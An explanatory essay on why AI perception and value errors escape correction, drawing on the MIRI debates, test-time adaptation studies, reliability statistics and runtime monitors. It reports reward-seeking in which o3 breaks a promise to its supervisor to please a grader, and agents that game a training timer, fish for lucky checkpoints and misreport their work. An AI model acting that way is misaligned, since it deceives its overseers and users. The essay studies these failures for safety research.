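Yudkowsky answered in the MIRI transcript that with beliefs "reality bites back". A false belief leads to a false prediction, and when an observation contradicts that prediction, the parts of the system that still work can detect the conflict and correct the belief. The machinery that corrects beliefs may also be faulty. Yudkowsky imagined a cosmic ray that flips a bit and makes an AI update its beliefs in the opposite direction to the evidence, but such an AI would soon stop working.

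He thought experience does not correct values in this way. If something altered a tenth of an AI's utility function, the other nine tenths would give the AI no reason to think the change was a mistake. An AI that wants to make paperclips can predict the results accurately, and no observation contradicts its desire for paperclips.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) also applies the argument to training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, penalises wrong predictions, and there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like. But many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so gradient descent can't penalise the bad ones among them. He concludes that capabilities will carry over to new situations further than alignment, the match between an AI's goals and the intended ones.

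His MIRI colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes good reasoning as an "attractor well", because many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately. He calls the goal that the reasoning serves a "free parameter". Both men cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who reproduced and made them intelligent enough to reach the Moon, but they also invented condoms. Soares accepts that developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can foresee the problem and adjust the training.

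*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a smaller example. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it uses a logarithm to model a suspension bridge, the results make no sense, so it looks for the error and finds it. Suppose instead that training meant to make the model nice also gave it a desire to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire and even dislike it, but whether it removes the desire depends on its other desires, which may also be wrong.

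Engineers freeze many perception modules before deployment, so gradient descent no longer corrects them. The rest of the robot may detect a failed prediction, but the same error will affect its behavior again unless the planner stores a correction for it or engineers retrain the module.

### Three conditions for correction

Experience can correct a perceptual error only if the agent observes the outcome, does so through something other than the faulty module, and does so before any irreversible harm. A delivery robot can fail to meet any one of these conditions.

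Suppose the robot misreads a red light, and a bus driver avoids hitting the robot only by braking so hard that passengers fall and are injured. The robot reaches the other kerb, as it predicted, and records a successful crossing without ever observing the injuries. Errors that make the robot too cautious can also escape correction. If it mistakes a poster for a person in its way and always takes another route, it never finds out that the path was clear.

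The robot might do better if it counted its near misses, but not if it counts them with the same detector. A detector that can't see unlit cyclists won't report near misses with them. Several detectors with a shared fault can seem accurate for the same reason, and an agent that tampers with its sensors can hide its failures from itself. A bumper that registers contact provides a separate check, but the software has to interpret the signal correctly. In the Cruise collision, the wheel speeds gave the software separate evidence of resistance from the trapped woman's body, but the software treated it as a mechanical fault.

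The evidence can also come too late. Suppose that whenever a parked van hides part of the road, the module reports a 0.05 per cent chance of an approaching vehicle, and the true figure is 0.5 per cent. The chance of making $n$ such crossings without meeting a vehicle is $0.995^n$, which is about 61 per cent for 100 crossings and 5 per cent for 600. So the robot could cross hundreds of times without any evidence of the error, and the first sign might be a crash. It would be safer for the robot to collect evidence while it waits to cross, by recording each prediction and using another sensor to check whether a vehicle comes past.

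A company with thousands of robots can learn from an accident that destroys one of them. After the collision in Tallinn injured passengers, Starship planned software changes that could protect other people. *AGI Ruin* says that "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors" when a system is so powerful that its failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky makes this point about alignment, but it would apply equally to a misperception by such a system.

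A system can't learn something it has no way to represent, even from timely, independent evidence. In 2013 Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI hard-coded to use a learning method that excludes some possibly true hypotheses. Such cases are fairly ordinary in perception, though Yudkowsky called them exotic. A detector with no class for electric scooters has to label them as something else, even if it mispredicts their speed every day.

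Yudkowsky's claim was only about drastic errors, and it gives much less reassurance about a module that is wrong once in 200 crossings.

### Categories that predictions do not settle

Some perceptual judgements would go uncorrected even if the agent observed everything that happened. Yudkowsky called a category natural if it helps to predict things, such as what a fourth example will be like after seeing three. Observation reveals mistakes about natural categories. For example, chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, and experiments eventually showed that they were wrong.

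His example of an unnatural category was whether Terri Schiavo was a person. Schiavo was an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Two people could agree on everything her body and brain would do and still disagree about whether she was a person in the morally important sense, so no prediction would show either of them to be wrong.

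Steinhardt thought an AI would learn such categories anyway, because it needs them to predict what people will do. He saw the problem as a lack of any connection between them and the AI's actions. Yudkowsky replied that the category an AI needs for prediction is whatever people will agree to, which includes anything they can be fooled into accepting. Steinhardt expected a good model to distinguish between agreement caused by an argument, by an emotional appeal, and by interference with the person's brain. The person's actual desires would be one of perhaps a thousand concepts in such a model.

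Amodei similarly thought that an AI that dealt with people over a long period might need to understand the difference between a drug addict and somebody living a fulfilled life. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent AI could predict both people from the details of how their brains work, without classifying one life as better.

Steinhardt is probably right that an AI would have the concepts, since it has to represent what judges mean by "person" to predict court rulings. But it would also have to represent what Schiavo's husband and parents meant by the word, and good predictions don't determine which of these concepts the AI should act on.

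This matters for perception modules because a planner's goals often depend on such categories. Imagine a care robot that must not lift a patient without consent. Let $c(s)$ be the module's judgement of whether the patient consents, and $r(s)$ everything else the planner cares about, such as getting the patient to an appointment on time. The utility function is then

$$U(s) = V\big(c(s),\, r(s)\big)$$

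Suppose two modules predict the patient's movements and words equally well, but only one counts a drowsy nod as consent. If that module replaces the other, $V$ is unchanged, but the robot will lift patients it would previously have left alone. The module therefore contains part of the robot's goal, and an accuracy test only shows whether its judgements match those of whoever labelled the test cases.

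On Yudkowsky's 2013 scale, a learned module that only informs beliefs was acceptable. The consent module seems to fit that description, but it can make the kind of error he feared most. His approval of vision modules is therefore safest for categories that an AI can check by making predictions. Most of what a delivery robot perceives falls into such categories, so it can avoid running people over without a theory of personhood. If it mistakes a poster for a person, it can discover the mistake by watching long enough to see that the "person" never moves.

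### Tying values to evidence

Steinhardt agreed that information about the world can't by itself determine what an AI should value, but argued that designers could still connect values to something that provides feedback. The AI would have a meta-utility function, which is a rule for working out its utility function from evidence. Mistakes about values would then be much like any other mistaken belief.

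His example was a system that learns preferences by watching someone drive. It might infer that smooth roads are good, slippery ones are worse, and leaving the road is very bad. Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible if programmers had already defined the types of road, but said he would be very impressed by a system that developed the concept of slipperiness by itself. He also said that designers would have to build in the link between evidence and values explicitly, whereas an AI gets feedback on its predictions anyway.

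For the care robot, designers could ask patients afterwards whether they had agreed to be lifted, and train the module on their answers. That would expose many mistakes, but the module would learn to predict what patients say afterwards, and some patients will say yes to avoid making a fuss. *AGI Ruin* argues more generally that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reproduce those errors. A capable AI could also earn good ratings by deceiving the raters. Feedback about values can therefore fail in the same way as a near-miss count made with a faulty detector, because the check shares the fault it is supposed to find.

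### Reward-seeking during training

An experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shows how this can happen. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one whose goal is the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

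They took an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of synthetic documents they had written, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

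| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the notable change is that it became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. As training went on, the model also increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership on neutral matters of programming style. The model's preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

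The late version's reasoning sometimes included the leadership's wishes. In one example, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, and broke its promise. This is close to what Steinhardt described in 2013, a system whose representation of what people want is unconnected to its actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, gives a simpler example. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

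In a sense, training had tied the model's goals to evidence, but only to evidence about what a grader would accept. Reinforcement learning couldn't correct this, because it rewarded approval. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's asymmetry, though it covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it can't show whether later safety training would have fixed the problem. The synthetic documents might also have changed more than the model's beliefs, although when Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified the right party.

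Two experiments had mixed results on how well developers can choose a model's values through training documents. Anthropic trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One set of documents attributed them to valuing affordability, and the other to pro-American values. Both models then learned from identical examples of those preferences, but each generalised towards the value in its own documents. The examples were consistent with either value, as Soares would expect, but the developers could use the documents to determine which one the model learned. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about aligned behaviour affected a model on tests similar to the documents, but in more realistic chat and agent tests it scored about the same as a model trained on documents about misaligned behaviour.

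### Objections to the asymmetry

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that, on the contrary, an AI's grasp of what people want should extend well beyond what it can do. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, and the reward models that judge a language model's answers are often just a small addition to the main network. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, illustrates Millidge's conclusion with a person who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one.

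This is a good reason to expect an AI to understand human preferences in unfamiliar situations. But the late version of o3 could recall that its developers wanted honesty and still break its promise, so understanding preferences doesn't ensure that an AI will act on them.

The review attributes much of the disagreement to how closely people supervise the AI. If people see each new option as it arises, they can judge it, and the AI can ask when it is unsure. An AI that makes discoveries on its own will meet options nobody has judged, though experience will still correct its factual mistakes. The care robot's designers are in the easier position because they can ask patients and nurses about each new kind of doubtful case, provided the module flags it as doubtful instead of reporting consent.

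## Whether a system can replace its own perception

A robot may learn from experience that its perception module keeps making the same mistake, but if the module is frozen, the mistake will continue until somebody trains a new one. Amodei expected in 2013 that a capable AI could build such modules itself. For a delivery robot that fails to detect cyclists without lights, the replacement would take five steps:

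1. Notice the weakness, for example because the radar registers an object that the camera network did not report.
2. Gather recordings of streets at night and label the cyclists in them.
3. Build a candidate by training a new network on these recordings.
4. Test the candidate against the old module on recordings that neither of them trained on.
5. Switch over, so that the planner starts using the candidate's output.

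The test is the weakest step because it needs correct answers, and the robot's cheapest source of answers is the module it wants to replace. Suppose the only question is whether a frame contains a cyclist. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ be the two modules' error rates, and $b$ the share of frames in which both are wrong. If the robot treats the old module's answers as correct, the candidate's measured error rate is the rate at which the two disagree:

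$$D = e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{new}} - 2b$$

If candidates are scored against the old module's output, and that module is wrong in 2 per cent of frames, a flawless candidate gets a measured error rate of 2 per cent, while one that repeats all the old module's mistakes gets zero. The test therefore favours the worse candidate, and every cyclist that only the better one detects is counted as a false alarm.

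Better answers have to come from people, a second sensor or a later view. For example, the robot could label a distant object once it is close enough to see it clearly. That works for errors caused by distance, but probably not for failing to detect a clean pane of glass.

Flawed labels do less damage in training than in testing, because a network can average out some of the random mistakes in its training labels. Anthropic had nine automated AI researchers look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. On a set of chat preferences, they recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct labels, in five days and at a cost of about $18,000. Two people who spent seven days tuning existing methods recovered 23 per cent. But both scores depended on a test set with correct answers, which a robot on the street doesn't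 have.

### Models that learn from their own predictions

Some methods skip the separate test and let a module adjust its parameters while it works. Researchers call this test-time adaptation. The most common version, entropy minimisation, makes the module more confident in whatever it already predicts. If the module gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

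which is zero when one class has all the probability. The method needs no labels, but a module that reports "clear" with complete certainty for every image also achieves zero entropy. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two such shortcuts, in which a model inflates its confidence in general or favours one dominant class. *CAMA* (2026) proves that if a model already ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, driving the entropy to zero gives that class all the probability.

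*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar et al., 2026) measured how often classifiers predicted a class before and after adapting in this way.

| Class and conditions | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geyser, in foggy photographs | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Tumour, at one new hospital | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Tumour, at another new hospital | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |

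The first classifier had 1,000 classes, and fog probably made many scenes look like the steam around a geyser. The photographs came from the highest fog level of ImageNet-C, which barely affected the vision-language models that Fauzan and Surya tested. In the tumour cases, a classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital adapted to images from others. After adapting, it labelled every image from the first new hospital normal, though adaptation helped at the second.

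Nielen and colleagues attribute the difference to how biased the predictions were at the start. New conditions can change how the network represents tumour images, so that many fall on the "normal" side of a fixed boundary. Entropy minimisation then pushes these images further from the boundary and pulls nearby images in the same direction, so each update starts from a more biased state. In their tests, the collapse did not happen when every predicted class had equal weight in the updates.

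Other collapses take longer to appear. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation on runs of 7.5 million images whose corruption changed gradually, as when fog turns to rain. On the easiest version, a network that never adapted was right 34.1 per cent of the time, while Tent, the original entropy-minimising method, averaged 3.9 per cent. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than no adaptation, and the exception also did worse when used with a different type of network.

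Some of these methods would have passed a shorter test. One of them, ETA, scored 43.8 per cent on an older benchmark a tenth as long, where the unadapted network scored 18.0 per cent. On the medium version of the new benchmark, ETA scored 1.1 per cent and the unadapted network 17.3 per cent. The best method overall simply adapted the network for 1,000 steps, reset it to its original parameters and started again, which gave 49.3 per cent on the easiest version.

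Many newer methods use two copies of the network. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose parameters are a slowly changing running average of the student's. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a teacher that never changes. The table gives the student's accuracy with one of the paper's two training methods.

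| | Short run | Same run repeated 20 times | Gradually changing benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Teacher follows student | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

The usual setting averages the two models' parameters at each update, with a weight of 99.9 per cent on the teacher's and 0.1 per cent on the student's. After $n$ updates, the teacher's original parameters have a weight of $0.999^n$, which is 37 per cent after 1,000 updates and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. As the student's parameters replace them, the student's mistakes make the teacher's labels worse, and the student then learns from those labels. Updating the teacher more slowly only postpones the problem. In one experiment, a teacher that kept a weight of 99.99 per cent at each update did better than the frozen one over 20 repeats but much worse over 100.

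With the second training method, the student became significantly more accurate than its frozen teacher, so a network can improve on an imperfect reference. But the reference has to stay fixed, as it does when the module periodically resets to its original parameters. Neither approach would add a class for electric scooters to a detector that lacks one, so both are better suited to coping with changed weather than to removing a blind spot.

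### How the risk of repeated changes adds up

A system that can replace its perception once can do so again, and each replacement might go wrong. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala urged the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) to develop imperfect safety measures alongside its mathematical theory. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a self-modifying AI must not have an independent chance of corrupting its goals at each change, because any such chance would add up to near certainty over a billion changes.

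His concern was goals, but the arithmetic applies equally to perception. If each change has an independent risk $r$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ changes is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

If each change carries a risk of 0.1 per cent, the cumulative risk is about 10 per cent after 100 changes, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 99.3 per cent after 5,000. To keep the cumulative risk below 1 per cent over a billion changes, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion.

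One commenter objected that a fault doesn't have to survive a billion changes, since the fourth or tenth generation of the system might repair it. Suppose each change breaks a working module with probability $r$ and repairs a broken one with probability $s$. In the long run, the module is broken a fraction $r/(r+s)$ of the time, which is about 1 per cent if $r$ is 0.1 per cent and $s$ is 10 per cent. The chance of at least one failure still approaches certainty as changes accumulate.

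Another participant answered that a system may never repair a bug in the part that decides which changes to make. The bug might even cause the system to mislabel other bugs. For such faults, $s$ is zero. If they make up a tenth of the failures, the chance of permanent damage is 9.5 per cent after 1,000 changes and 63 per cent after 10,000. The failure of the robot's old module to detect the cyclists is an example, if that module also supplies the answers for every later test.

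A further objection was that the failures share causes, since a single flaw in how the system modifies itself would put every change at risk. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a flaw and the procedure is otherwise perfect, the total risk never exceeds 10 per cent, however many changes the system makes. Early successes are also reassuring, but only about large flaws. Ten successful changes lower the probability of a flaw that spoils half of all changes from 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, but they lower the probability of a flaw that spoils one change in 1,000 only from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

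The same commenter suggested that the risk per change might shrink towards zero as a growing AI spends more computation on checking. The total risk stays small only if the risk per change shrinks fast enough. If the risk of the $k$-th change is $0.1\%/k^2$, the total never exceeds 0.17 per cent. If it is $0.1\%/k$, the total is only about 0.75 per cent after 1,000 changes, but failure is eventually certain. The commenter also warned that an AI might settle for a tiny fixed risk at each change to save computing power, in which case Yudkowsky's argument would apply again.

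Yudkowsky is right about systems in which every change brings a fresh risk of damage that later changes can't repair, but his critics are right about systems that keep some reliable means of detecting damage. Damage is easier to detect in perception than in goals, because a faulty perception module makes predictions that fail, while a corrupted goal does not. But the adaptation experiments show that perception can also do worse than the independence formula implies, since each bad update made the next one more likely to be bad. Resetting every 1,000 steps helped because no damage could last longer than that.

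### Goals defined in the old module's terms

Switching to a more accurate module can still cause trouble if the agent's goal refers to the old module's categories. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent models the world with classical physics, so its goal depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the new model at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its model of what exists, has changed and its goal may no longer have a clear meaning.

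The delivery robot would have a similar problem if its utility function penalised driving close to pedestrians but its new module output only which areas were occupied and how they were moving. The new description might predict collisions better, but it would have no category for pedestrians, so a person or procedure would have to decide which moving areas counted as people.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal with a function $\phi$ that gives, for each new state $s_1$, the probability that it corresponds to each old state $s_0$:

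$$U_{\text{new}}(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\, U(s_0)$$

De Blanc's program searches for a translation in each direction between the two models, so that each can reproduce the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings as closely as possible. In one example, an agent models its world as a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation the program found matched the ends with the ends, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

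The translation split the ambiguous middle place almost equally between the two inner places of the old corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the translated goal would have given that place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent could not have told from any observation whether its designers meant this.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors, so it would not cover a robot that replaces a camera network with one that also uses radar. Because the method compares only predictions, it can't help with the care robot's two consent modules, which predict equally well.

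He also considers defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes, but rejects this partly because an agent might tamper with the readings.

### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

A cautious designer might want the system to prove that its successor is trustworthy before it switches over. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, limits what such a proof can establish. Let $T$ be a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ proves $P$". The theorem says that

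$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

Suppose the present system and its successor both act only on what they can prove in $T$. To approve the successor, the present system must prove that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It therefore can't give general approval to a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, unless $T$ is inconsistent. A paper on self-modifying agents, cited by Demski and Garrabrant, calls this the Löbian obstacle. The present system could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but in a series of such successors, each would be weaker than the last.

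The theorem does not prevent a system from proving particular facts about a new network or from estimating its reliability statistically. The more basic obstacle for a perception module is that nobody can yet define a pedestrian or a cyclist precisely enough to state what to prove.

### AI systems that build AI

When Amodei made his prediction, no AI could do much AI research. By 2026, one OpenAI model had carried out the final stages of another's training by itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. The blogger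 Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays the evaluator METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is doing AI research.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In eight tasks, some of them about vision, each model designed experiments for a separate coding agent to run on a single graphics processor, then decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with less computing, by a factor of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

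These tasks came with a reliable score, which a robot replacing its own perception would lack. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the data for checking progress. The efficiency of two older Claude models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Both models then made their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took the test examples from its own training data, and the results of those tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained, which is closer to the independent evidence a robot would need.

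The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The best experts first measured how much the results varied between repeated runs and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test by the research group Fulcrum in which agents had to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. The classifier had to sort small photographs into ten classes with 94 per cent accuracy, and the record training time was 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 reduced it to 1.83 seconds, a genuine gain of 7.6 per cent, by starting the training on smaller versions of the images. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record.

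The timer had shown a gain of 22.0 per cent for Fable because some of Fable's changes affected only the measurement. Fable moved work outside the timed part of the program, paused for a minute to let the processor cool, and resubmitted equivalent code hoping to get a faster machine. In one of its final reports, it also took credit for parts of the network it had been given at the start.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, set a harder task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but only 15 per cent after allowing for the fact that it made training slower. Fable's method achieved no real improvement.

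Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a lucky one scored well. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such results carefully, which reduces the value of having an AI do the research.

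Searching through candidate perception modules for the best test score would bring back the optimizer's curse, because the winner would tend to be one whose score was too high. A fresh test set would reveal the error, provided that the system runs the test and reports the result honestly.

Agents also respond poorly to faults they have already noticed. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents worked on the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, and the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the problems the original authors found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

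Lack of originality is probably a smaller obstacle. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that agents' research ideas matched later published work only 18 per cent as often as people's ideas did. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the human submissions either. A robot that needs to detect unlit cyclists can probably do so with known methods and better data.

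Amodei was therefore largely right that AI could learn to build such modules, at least when people supply a trustworthy score. The evidence that an AI can produce that score itself and report it honestly is much weaker. No agent in these experiments replaced a perception module it was using, so the misleading results wasted only computing time and the effort of checking them.

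## Limiting the harm without understanding the module

Engineers can limit the harm from a perception module's errors without knowing how the module works or relying on the agent to repair it. The most obvious way is to test the module many times and deploy it only if it hardly ever fails. How well this works depends on how rare the failures have to be.

### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a module fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a run a 5 per cent chance is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

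$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 crossings without a failure, the delivery robot's engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 crossings. A large company could run enough tests to support a claim of one in a million. But Cruise estimated that a collision like its own would happen only once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers would need 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show by testing alone that a fix had made it rarer than that.

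To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would take 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met it, 10,000 copies would run for an average of about 114 years before the first failure.

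Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed one bug after another, and extrapolated the falling failure rate. One program would have reached the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Retraining a neural network to fix one failure can also change its output on every other input, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials then starts again from zero.

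Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. If all we know about a system is that it has run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is only about 50 per cent.

### When the conditions change

These calculations assume that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. In the MIRI transcript, Steinhardt said that Yudkowsky didn't seem to trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted such guarantees within their stated terms. If somebody draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw from that barrel to have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. But an AI that has worked 10,000 times in simulation faces different conditions when it is first used in the real world, so the simulated trials don't support the same guarantee.

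Conditions that were not tested can cause most of a module's failures even if they are rare. Suppose a module fails less than once in a million frames when tested in clear weather, but the robot then spends 1 per cent of its time in dense fog, where the module is wrong half the time. Its overall failure rate is then 0.5 per cent, at least 5,000 times the tested rate.

Amodei summed up the dispute as being about how to respond to complexity. One could try harder to get formal proofs, as Yudkowsky wanted, or give up on them and think more statistically, as Steinhardt preferred. Yudkowsky said he would prove theorems about the AI's reasoning, not about its environment. That may be a sensible aim for the part of an AI that modifies itself, but it helps little with perception, because a proof that the robot updates its beliefs correctly doesn't show that its camera can detect glass.

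Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, answered that some statistical guarantees don't need the barrel at all. In online learning, a system combines the predictions of $N$ models and learns after each round how well each one did. It then gives more weight to the models that have done well. If the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1, a standard result says that after $T$ rounds

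$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \text{average loss of the best model} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}}$$

This holds however the conditions change, even if an adversary chooses them. With 1,000 detectors and 10,000 frames, the last term is about 1.9 percentage points.

The guarantee is strong, but it is relative to the best available model. If all 1,000 detectors miss clean glass, the combination will miss it too. The robot also has to find out after each frame what was really there. A margin of 1.9 percentage points is far too wide for a decision that depends on a risk of 0.1 per cent, and narrowing it to 0.1 points would take about 3.5 million frames, during which the robot could have many accidents.

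In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how the method would handle his example of an AI that produces smiles and behaves well until it gains new powers. Steinhardt sketched an answer in which the AI can always ask its programmers, for a small fixed penalty, and does so whenever it is too uncertain. He admitted that the details were missing and that nothing can be guaranteed without some assumptions, since otherwise no one could rule out that moving a speck of dust would blow up the universe. His answer is close to letting the robot call an operator and has the same weakness, because an AI relying on the vision models that stayed confident in dense fog would not have asked.

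### Redundancy and shared causes

A second channel could reduce the testing needed if its errors are independent of the first channel's. Suppose the robot crosses only when a camera and a radar both report a clear road, and each wrongly reports a clear road once in 10,000 uses. If the errors are independent, both are wrong at the same time once in 100 million uses. Engineers could then support that figure by testing each channel about 30,000 times.

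Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a power fault or a mistake in the shared map. With $p$ for the failure rate of one channel and $\beta$ for the share of failures with a common cause, the joint failure rate is

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.00001 + 0.0000000081$$

or about one in 100,000. This is a thousand times worse than the figure for independent channels, and the common cause accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a third channel that the same cause affects would change almost nothing, so engineers gain more by reducing $\beta$.

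Engineers can't easily measure $\beta$, though. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often as independent programs would. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent.

In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, likely in part because some inputs are hard for everybody.

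### A monitor with a simple fallback

The second channel doesn't have to do the same job as the first. It can be much simpler, and only keep the system out of danger. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 why simplicity helps. If channel B is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B has a fault})$$

If channel A fails once in 10,000 uses and there is a 1 per cent chance that channel B has a fault, both fail together at most once in a million uses. The two channels don't have to fail independently for this multiplication to hold, because a channel with no faults never fails. However, the evidence for the two numbers must not depend on the same mistaken assumption.

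The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds a control system on this idea:

1. A complex controller, which may use neural networks, proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates where the system could be after one more step of that action.
3. If a simple fallback could still keep the system safe from every one of those positions, the monitor allows the action.
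4. Otherwise the fallback takes over until the system is well away from danger.

Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 m/s², and its monitor checks the distance to the nearest object every 0.2 seconds. The robot may travel 0.3 metres before the next check and then needs 0.75 metres to stop. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres, the monitor should brake whenever the reading is below 1.3 metres. The monitor doesn't use the object's label, so a label that kept changing, as in the Uber crash, wouldn't affect it.

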